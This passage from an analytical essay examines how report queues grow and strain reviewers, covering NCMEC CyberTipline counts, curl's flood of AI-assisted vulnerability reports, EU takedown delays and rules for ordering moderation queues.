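In 2024, NCMEC began letting large platforms *bundle* reports, so that thousands of people sharing the same viral meme could produce one report instead of thousands. A bundled report still lists every user and incident. The 20.5 million reports in 2024 covered 29.2 million separate incidents, according to Thorn's *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline report says about child safety*. The number of reports fell by 15.7 million that year, and bundling accounts for about 8.7 million of the drop, or 55%.

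The other seven million is a real decline in what companies reported, though not necessarily in abuse. NCMEC blames some companies for sending less, and it also blames end-to-end encryption, which prevents a service from reading its users' messages. Referrals for abuse material fell by about 24% between the first and second halves of 2024, according to NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights*.

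The small net increase in 2025, about 850,000 reports, was the result of larger increases and decreases. Amazon's training-data scan added nearly 1.1 million reports. Reports of online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes, rose by about 850,000 to 1.4 million. Child sex trafficking reports rose by about 80,000. These increases total about two million, so all other reports combined must have fallen by more than a million. Without Amazon's false positives, the 2025 total would be about 20.3 million, slightly below the year before.

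A change in the law explains much of the growth in enticement and trafficking reports. In 2024 Congress passed the REPORT Act, which required companies to report both. Previously, they had to report only abuse material. Trafficking reports from platforms rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, an increase that NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes directly to the Act. Some of the rise in enticement reports probably reflects more offending. Reports of financial sextortion, a type of enticement in which offenders obtain a sexual image and then demand money, increased by 37% in 2025. But enticement reports as a whole grew by 158%, and offending is unlikely to have grown that fast in one year.

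New detection tools also produce new reports. Meta (2026) acknowledged in a letter to Grassley that, after it widened scanning on Instagram, it sent NCMEC and the police a temporary wave of duplicates and near-duplicates in mid-2025. The size of this wave is unclear. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) mentions a technical fault at Meta that caused about 3,900 duplicate reports. If those made up the whole wave, it was trivial compared with Meta's 11 million reports.

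The clearest evidence that detection affects report volumes comes from the European Union, which barred platforms from voluntarily scanning for abuse material in December 2020. Reports for EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption let scanning resume, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Abuse itself almost certainly did not fall that much. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, so reports could well fall again, even if generated images become more common.

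Over a longer period, the number of people online matters most. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) found that CyberTipline reports had grown linearly over the preceding decade, largely in step with the number of social media accounts. It found no statistically relevant effect of the pandemic on volume. The data were limited, because only about half of the companies published meaningful and reasonably accurate figures. The study predates the jump in AI-linked reports and the 2024 fall in the total.

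Linear growth in load is much easier to keep up with than compound growth. Suppose the load grows each year by a fraction *a* of its starting level, and capacity grows by a fraction *r* of its own starting level. If utilisation starts at *u*₀, the load overtakes capacity only if *u*₀*a* is greater than *r*, and it does so after (1 − *u*₀) / (*u*₀*a* − *r*) years. In the last section, the office that started at 50% utilisation and added a fifth of its original staff every year filled up after about five and a half years, because its load grew by a compound 30% a year. If the load had instead grown by 30% of its original level each year, utilisation would have risen towards 75% without reaching it.

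The same study rejects the common claim of an "explosion" of abuse material but accepts that the volume of reports to the CyberTipline has brought NCMEC close to breaking point. Steady growth is enough to overload an organisation whose staff and tools grow more slowly.

After the revision, AI-linked reports make up only about 2% of the 2025 total. They grew quickly, by about 330,000 that year, while the total without Amazon's false positives fell slightly. AI affected the 2025 count most through Amazon's attempt to clean its training data, which produced a million reports with no AI-made images in them. Amazon could file those reports with very little effort, but human reviewers had to check them.

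### Other queues

Some companies are sending more reports to the CyberTipline and others are sending fewer. Snapchat's reports fell 36%, from 1,174,698 in 2024 to about 752,000 in 2025. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sent about 135,000 in 2025 and more than 127,000 in 2026 by the time Senator Grassley published xAI's reply that June, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*. xAI had also resubmitted its earlier reports with more information about users, and if those are counted again, part of its increase does not come from new reports.

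The notices that people file under the EU's Digital Services Act are a poor guide to AI's effect so far. The harmonised figures begin in July 2025, so they have no baseline from before generative AI spread. Trujillo and colleagues also found a mismatch in Snapchat's figures of a factor of almost 600, far larger than any plausible growth in a single year.

Services also differ in how much human work a notice takes. Each of Tumblr's notices needed a person's attention, while software on other services merges or closes some notices automatically. A platform can also change its notice count by redesigning its menus so that more users choose the illegal-content form over the ordinary report button.

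Volunteer communities provide even fewer numbers. Gilbert's account is good evidence of the extra work at Reddit's AskHistorians, but it contains no report counts that could show a trend. On Wikipedia, any editor can undo a bad edit without reporting it, so much of the review there never enters a queue.

Figures for open-source software are firmer because submissions are public. Lamb reported a surge of first-time contributors at Apache DataFusion, which increased the number of items awaiting human review. The timing makes AI a plausible cause, but DataFusion is a single popular project, and some of its new contributors would have come anyway.

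### From report counts to reviewer hours

The work that reports create depends on how many arrive, what share of them need a person, and how many minutes each of those takes. A published count covers only the first. Suppose a team receives 1,000 reports a day and software closes 520 of them as duplicates. The other 480 need five minutes each, which makes 40 hours of work. If companies start bundling reports and the number of duplicates drops to 120, the count falls by 40%, but the team still has 40 hours of work. If the count instead stays at 1,000 but 600 reports need a person for six minutes each, the work rises by half, to 60 hours.

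How reports are routed can matter just as much. Meta and NCMEC had agreed that certain low-priority reports, about sexualised conversations without aggravating factors, should go to the police for information only. Meta says it discovered in January 2026 that a coding error at NCMEC was sending them straight to the regional task forces that investigate crimes against children. Fixing the error cut the number of reports the task forces received about matters other than abuse material by roughly 45%. Meta has an interest in blaming someone else, but if its figure is right, the error had nearly doubled the number of these reports.

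In its *Data Insights*, NCMEC warns that its figures represent "only a level of reporting" and measure neither the prevalence of crimes nor the number of children abused. The count is still useful for planning storage, software and the first automated checks, which must handle every report. Staffing needs depend on how many reports remain after software removes the duplicates, and how long people spend on them. NCMEC publishes the numbers of unique and labelled files, which is more than most organisations do, but its annual report omits the hours its analysts worked.

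## When the reports themselves are cheap to write

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have published rough estimates of how long they spend on each security report. The project is small, but the program has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Anyone who thinks they have found a security flaw in it can report it privately to a team of six or seven experienced maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and works on it full time, often writes about how many reports arrive, how many are right and how much work they take.

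### Few reports, then many bad ones

From April 2019, curl ran a bug bounty that paid about $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one, once the team had confirmed it. The project had received 477 reports by October 2024 (Stenberg, 2024, *curl bug-bounty stats*). The team confirmed 73 (15%) as security vulnerabilities. Another 92 described real bugs that had no effect on security, and 311 described no bug at all.

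Those 311 did little harm because the worse a report was, the faster the team could dismiss it, usually within minutes. Long, well-presented reports that turned out to be wrong took much more time. "The better crap we get, the worse the problem gets," Stenberg wrote, and he named AI as one possible author of such reports.

Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that curl received about two reports a week in the first half of 2025, and that only about 5% were genuine. He classed about a fifth as "AI slop". One report from that May cited a function that curl doesn't contain and included a record of a debugging session that never took place. Stenberg said at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels, that it looked credible enough for him to waste "far too much time" on it (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

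The rate kept rising. By September the team was getting three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). His *Daniel's week* emails of 13, 20 and 27 December 2025 mention six, twelve and nine reports respectively. The team had confirmed two of these 27 reports when he wrote. One report was 736 lines long. In his FOSDEM slides, *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), Stenberg estimated that 30% to 70% of submissions were slop, but said the exact rate was hard to assess.

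The team tried several deterrents. It added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after three or four people answered honestly, submitters stopped admitting to it. It also banned users, but they could open a new account the next day. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. It also moved its queue from HackerOne, a commercial platform for vulnerability reports, to GitHub, where the project keeps its code.

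### Then good ones, in larger numbers

Stenberg wrote in an email of 12 February 2026 that fewer reports came in at first, but that some slop reached the new inbox too. GitHub's tools for handling private reports disappointed the team. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without payments, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl security moves again*.

The reports were much better from then on. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by late April slop was no longer a problem and the confirmed share was back at 15% to 16%. More of the remaining reports also described real bugs. Almost every reporter now used AI. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, or one every 20 hours on average, by Stenberg's count in an email of 18 April 2026.

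A month later, in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), he described a team close to exhaustion. He was spending almost all his days on security reports and working more than ever, beyond his normal week of 50 hours or more. His wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and he was worried about his teammates. Halfway through the release cycle, twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for publication, already a record for one release. In an email on 12 June, Stenberg reported that the number had reached eighteen.

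Stenberg's email of 5 June 2026 mentions an apology to curl's developers because security reports had kept him from reviewing their proposed changes. Those changes were in a separate queue whose volume had not surged, but the same people had to review both.

### Hours per confirmed flaw

The cost of finding one real flaw through a report queue depends on two numbers:

hours per confirmed flaw = hours per report / valid share

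If each report takes two hours to check and the team confirms one in ten as a vulnerability, it spends 20 hours per confirmed vulnerability. The valid share here includes only confirmed vulnerabilities, so reports of ordinary bugs don't count as valid, even though they are useful.

Stenberg's published rates of two reports a week and nine a week cover different spans, the first half of 2025 and part of December. Comparing either with spring 2026 would give a misleading growth rate. *The pressure* provides one consistent series. Reports in spring 2026 were arriving at slightly more than one a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Taking one a day as seven a week gives 3.5 a week for 2025 and about 1.6 for 2024. The 2024 figure is close to the earlier average of about 1.7 a week, based on 477 reports in five and a half years.

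The time per report is less certain. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. The table uses 3.5 person-hours, based on three or four people spending an hour each, and includes a second row for spring 2026 in which each report takes twice as long.

| Period | Reports per week | Confirmed share | Hours per report (assumed) | Hours of assessment per week | Hours per confirmed flaw |
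|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.6 | 15% | 3.5 | 5 | 23 |
| 2025 | 3.5 | below 5% | 3.5 | 12 | more than 70 |
| Spring 2026 | 7 | 15–16% | 3.5 | 25 | 23 |
| Spring 2026, slower assessment | 7 | 15–16% | 7 | 49 | 45 |

February 2026 is missing because Stenberg gave no count for it. The spring rows use April's confirmed share. The twelve flaws waiting in late May had built up over about four weeks. That rate of three a week suggests the confirmed share had risen to around 40% by then. At 3.5 hours per report, each confirmed flaw would have taken about nine hours.

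Each confirmed flaw took less review time in spring 2026 than in 2025. Even at April's share of valid reports, this would have held unless the time per report had more than tripled, to about 11 hours. But the weekly workload doubled, even with no change in the time per report. To keep it at the 2025 level, the team would have had to assess each report in half the time. With a higher share of valid reports, reviewers confirm more flaws per hour, but their total hours fall only if fewer reports arrive or each one takes less time.

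The volunteers' time was probably the tightest constraint. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he wrote that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it. Six colleagues with three hours each would have 18 hours a week between them. If each report takes an hour from two or three of them, reports took up about nine hours a week in 2025 and 17.5 in spring 2026, which is 97% of the volunteers' time before they do any other work on the project. Stenberg gave three hours as an illustration, not a measurement, and some of his colleagues clearly do far more. But the example shows how a team can reach its limit while its only full-time member still has time left.

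The reporter's costs are tiny in comparison. Contrast Security describes an AI scan of a large business application that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Assuming each takes 30 minutes to review, checking them all would cost $128,000 in staff time. Each finding cost about nine cents to produce and would cost $36 to check, about 400 times as much. Contrast sells security software, so it benefits from making the problem look large. Stenberg (2026) quotes the example in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides from October.

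The same figures imply a wage of about $72 an hour. At that rate, the 70 hours of review per confirmed flaw in 2025 would have been worth about $5,000, while curl's average reward up to October 2024 was $1,220. Even when curl was paying bounties, the reviewers' time, much of it unpaid, was probably worth more than the rewards.

### Why better reports take longer

A reviewer can reject an invented report as soon as one checkable detail, such as a function name, turns out to be false. A careful report passes those early checks and needs a full assessment, which includes discussing its severity with colleagues and the reporter.

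In his October slides, Stenberg describes AI tools as very good at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. Many reports therefore describe a real bug but misjudge its importance. The team has to do nearly all the work a true vulnerability would need before it can tell the difference. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then reclassified it as an ordinary bug.

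Suppose the team can dismiss a hopeless report in ten minutes, while a credible one takes six hours of work in total. Before 2025, about 35% of reports described either a vulnerability or a real bug. If only those were credible, the average report took 2.2 hours. If the credible share rises to 70%, the average rises to about 4.3 hours. Since reports have also grown from 1.6 a week to seven, the weekly work increases more than eightfold, while the number of reports increases four to five times. The ten minutes, the six hours and the 70% are assumptions, but Stenberg does say that assessment takes hours to days per issue and that higher-quality reports take longer.

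Confirmed flaws also create work that false reports don't. Someone has to write a fix, find out when the mistake entered the code, and publish a detailed advisory. The fix is usually quick to write, but reporters rarely supply one.

These delays would not show up in the time to a first reply, the most visible measure of speed. The median was under an hour in the years up to October 2024, and the average was still under an hour in September 2025, after the volume had risen. Acknowledging a report takes little effort, so a team can keep replying quickly while assessments pile up.

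### A month with the queue closed

The curl project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the HackerOne form would close on 1 July and reopen on 3 August, and that the team would ignore any reports sent by email. Ordinary bug reports, code changes and support for paying customers continued. The team also postponed the next release by two weeks to leave time for any backlog.

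The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing code and fixing neglected parts of the project. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the pause possibly their best decision in a long while. He knew of one person who emailed him a report anyway. The rules of the international vulnerability-numbering system require a response within 72 hours to some critical flaws, but no such case came up. He added that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained anything from the pause.

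The first new report arrived 30 minutes after the form reopened. According to Stenberg's email of 8 August 2026, seven came in during the first week, the team confirmed one of them as a minor vulnerability, and the avalanche he had feared did not happen. At the spring rate of one a day, about 33 reports would have arrived during the closure. If people had held all of those until the form reopened, the first week would have brought about 40.

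That week matches one in early April, for which Stenberg also counted seven reports and one confirmation in his email of 11 April 2026. So most of the reports that might have come in July were never written, went elsewhere or came later. Some reporters may have lost interest, and several may have been about to report the same flaw. It's unlikely that people everywhere had stopped looking for flaws, because Stenberg was also on other projects' security teams and saw no real slowdown there.

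The relief did not last long. A few days before the release of 2 September, the team had to stop assessing reports to prepare the new version properly. It then faced what Stenberg's email of 5 September 2026 called an "extensive queue". Most of the waiting reports came from a single company, Aisle, which uses AI to search for flaws. Amazon's false positives at NCMEC showed how one sender can fill a queue with bad reports, and Aisle did much the same with reports that included real vulnerabilities.

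### The autumn of 2026

Stenberg writes in *curl 8.23.0* that the 14 October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities after a cycle of only 42 days. That is four a week, up from about three a week in May and early June. If 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed, as in April, four a week would require about 26 reports a week. It's more likely that some of the fixes came from the queue the team had in September, that a larger share of reports was correct, or both.

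The team had planned this release for the end of October but moved it forward because one report revealed a much more serious flaw than the rest, the first that curl had rated "high" since October 2023. Counting hours per confirmed flaw gives this report the same weight as a trivial one. In the years up to October 2024, only three of the 477 reports, or one in 159, led to a high-severity vulnerability. A tired team that started skimming reports would therefore save a lot of time and usually not miss a flaw this serious.

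By then the team had six members, one fewer than a year earlier. New members join by invitation and need long experience with the project, so the team can't add people quickly when reports increase. In his October slides, Stenberg expected backlogs to grow, since the tools keep improving and the number of maintainers isn't rising as fast. He also thought the flow of reports would probably slow down eventually. Many of the flaws had been in the code for years, and the team only has to fix each one once.

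### Did ending the payments improve the reports?

Reports were terrible in January and good by the end of March. The end of the bounty on 1 February may have contributed, but the hosting platform also changed twice in the same weeks, and the AI tools were improving throughout.

The platform is the least likely cause, because HackerOne hosted the queue during the bad months of 2025 and again during the good months of 2026. The move to GitHub may well explain part of the dip in February, when reporters had to find a new form.

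Ending the payments removed one motive for sending bad reports. Stenberg suspected that people labelled everything critical because the top reward had reached $10,000. But according to Brockmeier, he posted on 4 February that early data suggested the change "may not make much difference". A FOSDEM audience member described a 600% increase in reports at a project that had never offered a bounty, so money can't be the only motive.

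Money alone also explains the counts poorly. In the consistent series, about 3.3 reports a week failed to qualify as vulnerabilities in 2025. In spring 2026, the figure was about 5.9 a week at April's confirmed share, or about four at the higher share that the May figures suggest. Fewer of the failed reports were invented and more described real bugs, but the total rose. Overall report volume was also rising before the payments ended, and the nine reports a week in December 2025 exceeded the spring average.

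Better tools are a more convincing explanation for the good reports, because some of those reports arrived while the bounty was still running. In October 2025 the team finished working through 809 possible problems that tools from Aisle and ZeroPath had flagged. About 15% led to fixes, according to Stenberg's email of 17 October, though that figure covers bugs of every kind. People using AI tools had also found all three vulnerabilities that were awaiting publication in mid-December. Expert users with good tools were therefore already finding real bugs before February, and from March many more people seem to have had access to something similar.

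In spring 2026, people from more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, reported the same change when Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon. The poll was informal, and overloaded maintainers had more reason to answer it, but the responses make it hard to believe that the cause was specific to curl, such as the end of its bounty on 1 February.

The most plausible explanation is that better tools brought most of the good reports, while the end of the bounty discouraged some of the worst ones. We can't tell how many from curl's figures; that would require comparing similar projects that kept paying bounties with those that stopped. Public credit may also still attract people to this queue, since curl names reporters in its public advisories and the surge affected only vulnerability reports, not ordinary bug reports or code contributions.

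### Other bug-report queues

The Internet Bug Bounty, the HackerOne programme that had funded curl's rewards, paused its own payouts in spring 2026. Stenberg thought the growing volume of reports had contributed to the decision. Several other open-source projects copied curl's month off.

Larger organisations fixed more flaws too. Stenberg's slides list 127 security fixes in Chrome in spring 2026, up from 30, and at least 52 at Apple, up from 20. These figures don't show how many wrong reports the companies' staff read. Google and Apple can pay people to read them, while Stenberg's public requests for funding brought little. When curl exempted paying customers from the July closure, no new companies signed up for a support contract.

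Even professional reporters can submit a low share of valid reports. In June 2026 an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and submitted 22 issues. A week later the curl team had confirmed one as a vulnerability. Some of the others may have been useful bug reports, but the team had to assess them all.

### How these queues differ from content moderation

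curl's team receives about as many reports in a week as the ten moderators in the earlier examples decide in four minutes. It still struggles, because each report can take several people several hours. Counting reports is therefore a poor way to compare the two kinds of queue.

One advantage of security reports is that reviewers can often test the central claim by checking whether the program misbehaves as described. Moderators judging whether a joke is hateful have no equivalent test. Judging severity is more like moderation, and curl's team sometimes overrules a reporter who insists that a flaw is worse than it is.

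Duplicate reports are harder to handle than repeated images, which software can match. When several people run similar AI tools on curl, they may describe the same flaw in different words, and someone has to understand the reports to see that they match.

The supply of real violations also differs. People post on a social network every second, so moderators never run out of new violations. A program contains a limited number of flaws at any time, although developers add some with each change. Each fix leaves one fewer to find, so if reporters find flaws faster than developers add them, the number of valid reports should eventually fall. The number of wrong reports has no such limit, since a tool can generate them even about flawless code.

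curl could also close its queue for a month, because no law required it to keep reading. Neither the large platforms in the EU nor NCMEC could reasonably do the same.

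## How long reports wait and which are read first

A service that can't close its queue has to let some reports wait, but the published waits are mostly short. In most platforms' EU transparency reports for 2024, the median time between a notice and the platform's action was under 24 hours (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*).

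### What the published times measure

Truong and colleagues also measured a longer interval, from when someone posted an item to when the platform removed it. They used the EU's database of statements of reasons for 2024 and kept only removals the platform had labelled as illegal content. The estimated average delay was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. The delay also varied widely by type of content.

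| Type of illegal content | YouTube, average days online | TikTok, average days online |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 12 | 10 |
| Defamation | 36 | 5 |
| Child endangerment | 88 | 1 |
| Copyright | 276 | no estimate |
| Privacy | 2,362 | 8 |
| Fraud | no estimate | 54 |

YouTube's overall figure mostly reflects copyright, which made up 92% of its removals in the sample. The privacy figure, about six and a half years, probably comes from people who found old videos of themselves and complained. So most of the delay seems to come before anyone reports the item. The database doesn't include the date of the notice, so nobody can tell exactly how much of the delay came before the report. The sample is also unusual because platforms rarely base decisions on the law.

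Unannounced tests measure the queue more directly. In November and December 2025, organisations with expertise in hate speech tested the platforms by reporting posts to them. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube reviewed most of these notices within 24 hours, according to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026). The target for review within 24 hours is only 50%, however, so a platform could meet it and leave almost half the notices waiting for weeks. All the platforms except X also disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors, often because the testers had used the wrong reporting channel.

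The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* gives a fuller breakdown for an earlier round of testing, under the previous version of the code. Companies assessed 64.4% of notices within a day, another 12.7% within two days and another 21.5% within a week, while the remaining 1.4% took longer. The median was therefore under 24 hours, but the slowest 5% all took more than two days.

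EU transparency reports in the new common format split their data by type of content, country and month, as Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains. That should make it easier to compare, say, hate speech with copyright. Small services may receive too few notices of each type for a median to be informative. Automattic lists 120 notices for Tumblr, of which seven concerned privacy, and the median of seven times is the fourth-fastest. Automattic also defines its median as the time to respond to a notice "and/or" act on it, so a reply alone might count.

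NCMEC, the US clearinghouse, reports that online services took an average of 2.6 days in 2025 to remove images and videos after it had reviewed them and sent a notice. It issued more than 172,000 such notices that year, fewer than one for every hundred reports it received. The takedown time excludes any wait before NCMEC's review, and its annual report has no figure for how long reports waited before an analyst opened them.

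An average can also hide a few very slow cases. If services removed nine files in ten after exactly one day, an overall average of 2.6 days would mean that the remaining tenth took 17 days on average.

### When a late decision still helps

A day's wait matters more when an item reaches its audience quickly. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, followed more than two million Facebook posts by US news publishers in the winter of 2020–21. Posts received 90% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) within 30 hours. Posts that disappeared in ordinary times had a median lifetime of 21 hours, and removal prevented only about 21% of the engagement they were predicted to receive if left up.

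A simple curve gives a feel for these numbers. If engagement fades at a constant rate and 90% arrives in the first 30 hours, the share still to come after *t* hours is:

share remaining = 0.1^(*t*/30)

Six hours after a post appears, 63% of its engagement is still to come. That share falls to 20% after 21 hours, 16% after a day and less than 3% after two days. The 21-hour value is close to the 21% that Goldstein and colleagues estimated, although real removals happened at many different times. If a user reports a post six hours after it appears and the platform decides exactly 24 hours later, the decision meets a 24-hour target, but the post has already had 90% of its engagement.

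The researchers checked for missing Facebook posts once a day, so they could have missed posts that Facebook removed within hours, and they couldn't tell whether Facebook or the publisher had deleted a post. But a later study of Facebook, *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025), gave a similar result. It proposed "prevented dissemination" as a standard measure of what removals achieve. In its data, removals prevented 24% to 30% of predicted engagement, according to Northeastern University (2025), and most of the removed posts were some form of spam.

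Viral posts leave reviewers a little more time. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group, found that around 78% of non-viral posts got 80% of their lifetime engagement within one day, while viral posts took two days.

Truong and colleagues simulated the effect of delay on a network of about 10,000 accounts. When removal took less than nine hours on average, both the illegal content in circulation and people's exposure to it fell by at least 95%. With an average of one day, exposure fell by only about 60%, and beyond 46 days removal made almost no difference to the amount in circulation. The simulation predicts a greater benefit from removal after one day than the Facebook data suggest, partly because some simulated posts disappear within hours even when the average is a day. It also assumes that illegal posts are as appealing as legal ones.

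Late decisions still matter for material that people continue to view. People can keep watching a pirated film for years, and abuse images of a single child have recirculated for two decades. Delay also harms innocent posters when software hides a post until a person approves it. By the time a moderator approves a legitimate question, the discussion may be over.

### How a median can hide a failing queue

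Suppose software closes 600 of 1,000 reports within minutes, people read 250 after 30 hours, and nobody ever reads the other 150. The median wait is only minutes, whether it is calculated over the 850 closed reports or all 1,000, because software closed more than half of the reports in both cases.

The table below compares this queue with two worse ones. In the second queue, reviewers review only 100 reports, each after a ten-day wait. In the third, they have stopped work.

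| Figure | 250 read after 30 hours | 100 read after ten days | None read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, closed reports | minutes | minutes | minutes |
| 95th percentile, closed reports | 30 hours | 10 days | minutes |
| 95th percentile, all reports | never decided | never decided | never decided |
| Median, reports that people read | 30 hours | 10 days | no such reports |
| Share never decided | 15% | 30% | 40% |

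The 95th percentile is the time within which 95% of reports get a decision. It exposes the slow queue, but the service has to include open reports in the calculation. Otherwise, the figure falls back to minutes once the reviewers stop work. A separate median for reports that people read would also keep quick software decisions from masking delays in human review.

The age of the open backlog is another useful warning. If 1,000 such reports arrive every day and 150 of each day's reports stay open unread, the backlog reaches about 4,500 after 30 days, with an average age of about 15 days. A service can lower the average age by closing old reports automatically, so it should also publish the share of reports closed unread.

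"Closed" doesn't have a standard meaning either. According to TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from an association of trust and safety professionals, some companies count a report as closed only after a decision on the content. Others also count reports that no longer need review, for example because someone has already deleted the post. That can be sensible, but a report shouldn't count as a quick success if the post came down after most of its audience had seen it.

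The EU's templates, whose medians can already leave out rejected notices, don't ask for the share of reports that nobody read.

### Reports that nobody reads

In March 2020, when the pandemic left Facebook short of moderators, the company began relying more on software to choose which reports moderators would review. It sent some users a message citing a high volume of reports and adding that "we weren't able to review your report this time". Facebook was still sending the message in 2023, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole*.

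Meta, Facebook's owner, told Axios that it chose which posts to leave unreviewed partly by how serious the threat seemed and how many people were likely to see them. It declined to say how many. The article's author had reported anti-transgender comments on their own post, and Facebook removed none of them until the author contacted the company's press office. It then took down all but three. Facebook had earlier said it couldn't review at least one of the comments it removed, so an unread report could be correct, though we can't tell from one journalist's experience how often this happened.

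It is unclear whether Facebook still shows the message in 2026, or how many reports go unread there. Recent research still treats unread items as a normal part of moderation. The November 2026 version of the queue model by Gocmen and colleagues counts the views a harmful post gets until a person reviews it, or until the end of the period if nobody does. The EU's duty to decide on notices in good time doesn't cover ordinary reports made under a platform's own rules.

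### How Reddit's volunteers choose

Most commercial platforms order their queues with software that outsiders can't inspect, but Reddit's volunteer moderators can choose what to review first. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 moderators about the site's moderation queue, which collects posts and comments that users have reported or that software has flagged or hidden.

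The researchers messaged the moderators of 1,400 communities to invite them to take part. They stopped early, in April 2025, when an unrelated study on Reddit, done without a community's consent, caused widespread distrust of researchers. The respondents moderated 408 communities and averaged five years' experience. Many questions were open-ended, and one researcher sorted the answers into themes.

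All but four respondents used the queue. Of those who did, 56, a little over half, described working through it in order at least part of the time. Some started with the newest reports because those conversations were still going on. Others started with the oldest because it seemed fairer, or because they didn't want to leave a legitimate post hidden. One moderator thought the order didn't matter as long as someone reviewed everything.

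Other moderators chose what to read first by the source of the report. Some started with users' reports because someone had cared enough to complain, while others started with posts that software had hidden, in case the software had made a mistake. One respondent advised new moderators to put human reports first but started with a list that also included hidden posts. Moderators also disagreed about whether to read posts first, because more people see them, or comments, because they are more likely to contain personal attacks.

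A handful of moderators used several steps, and might clear the obvious cases, then work from oldest to newest while moving severe reports forward. The moderator whose advice gave the study its title looked for threads with clusters of reports and dealt with those first.

The time per report varied widely. One moderator could clear a queue of up to 150 items in under ten minutes, or about four seconds each. But more than 84% of respondents at least sometimes left the queue to find more context, such as the rest of the conversation or the user's history. Some skipped difficult reports and left them for a colleague, which means the hardest reports wait longest if everyone on a team does it.

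Volunteers also lose time by working on the same items. Nearly three-quarters had experienced a "collision", in which two moderators handled the same report at the same time. Most found collisions rare, but they were more frequent in large teams. One moderator with an almost permanent backlog called them a waste of time.

The study is good evidence that volunteers' methods vary, but weak evidence of how common each method is. The researchers found communities through people who had posted in forums about moderation, who may be unusually engaged. The researchers also relied on what moderators wrote about their own habits, and did not measure which reports they opened first or how long the others waited.

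### Three rules for ordering a queue

Under *first come, first served*, reviewers always take the oldest report. The rule is easy to explain and every report is eventually reviewed, but it works badly when the queue is overloaded. The ten reviewers from the earlier examples can decide 120 reports an hour. If 132 arrive each hour, a new report waits about 17 hours after a week of overload and 34 hours after two. On the Facebook curve, a post that someone reports immediately has had 73% of its engagement after 17 hours and 92% after 34, so reviewers end up spending all their time on posts that most of the audience has already seen.

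Facebook did something similar after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. From 12 January it removed 1,416 older posts, and Goldstein and colleagues estimate that the removals prevented less than 1% of the posts' engagement. Reading the newest reports first would avoid this problem, but in an overloaded queue the oldest reports would never get a decision.

Under *most severe first*, a person or program scores each report for severity, and reviewers take the highest-scoring report next. A credible threat of violence goes ahead of a misleading advertisement, however long the advertisement has waited. This order fits most people's sense of what matters, but it doesn't account for how long each review takes.

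The third rule ranks reports by the harm they do per minute of waiting, divided by the time they take to review. Suppose a threat does 6 units of harm a minute and takes ten minutes to review, while a scam does 2 units a minute and takes two minutes. If the reviewer starts with the threat, the decisions come after ten and twelve minutes, and the total harm is 6 × 10 + 2 × 12 = 84. Starting with the scam reduces the total to 2 × 2 + 6 × 12 = 76, even though the threat does three times as much harm per minute, because the threat is delayed by only two minutes.

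The same comparison works for any two reports. Let *c* be the harm per minute of waiting and *m* the minutes a review takes. Reading report 1 first delays report 2 by *m*₁ minutes, which costs *c*₂*m*₁. Reading report 2 first costs *c*₁*m*₂. Report 1 should therefore go first if *c*₂*m*₁ is less than *c*₁*m*₂, which is the same as:

*c*₁ / *m*₁ > *c*₂ / *m*₂

Sorting the queue by *c* / *m*, highest first, then gives the lowest total harm, because any other order contains two neighbouring reports that could be swapped to reduce it. Queueing theorists call this the *cμ* rule, where *μ* is the speed of review, 1 / *m*.

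To use the calculation, someone has to decide how many minutes of a scam are as bad as one minute of a threat, and mathematics can't settle that. The calculation also assumes that reported content does the same harm every minute it waits for review. If the harm per minute rises with the wait, the rule can use the harm from the next minute's delay instead, and older reports gradually move up the queue. Online posts often become less harmful as their audience moves on, so large platforms also try to predict how many people will see each one.

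### Reports that never reach the front

A strict priority rule can keep waits short for urgent reports while the rest wait far too long. When 119 reports arrive each hour and the ten reviewers can handle 120, the simple model predicts that a report will be finished an average of one hour after it arrives. Suppose 100 of the 119 are urgent, and reviewers always handle those first, even if they have to interrupt other work.

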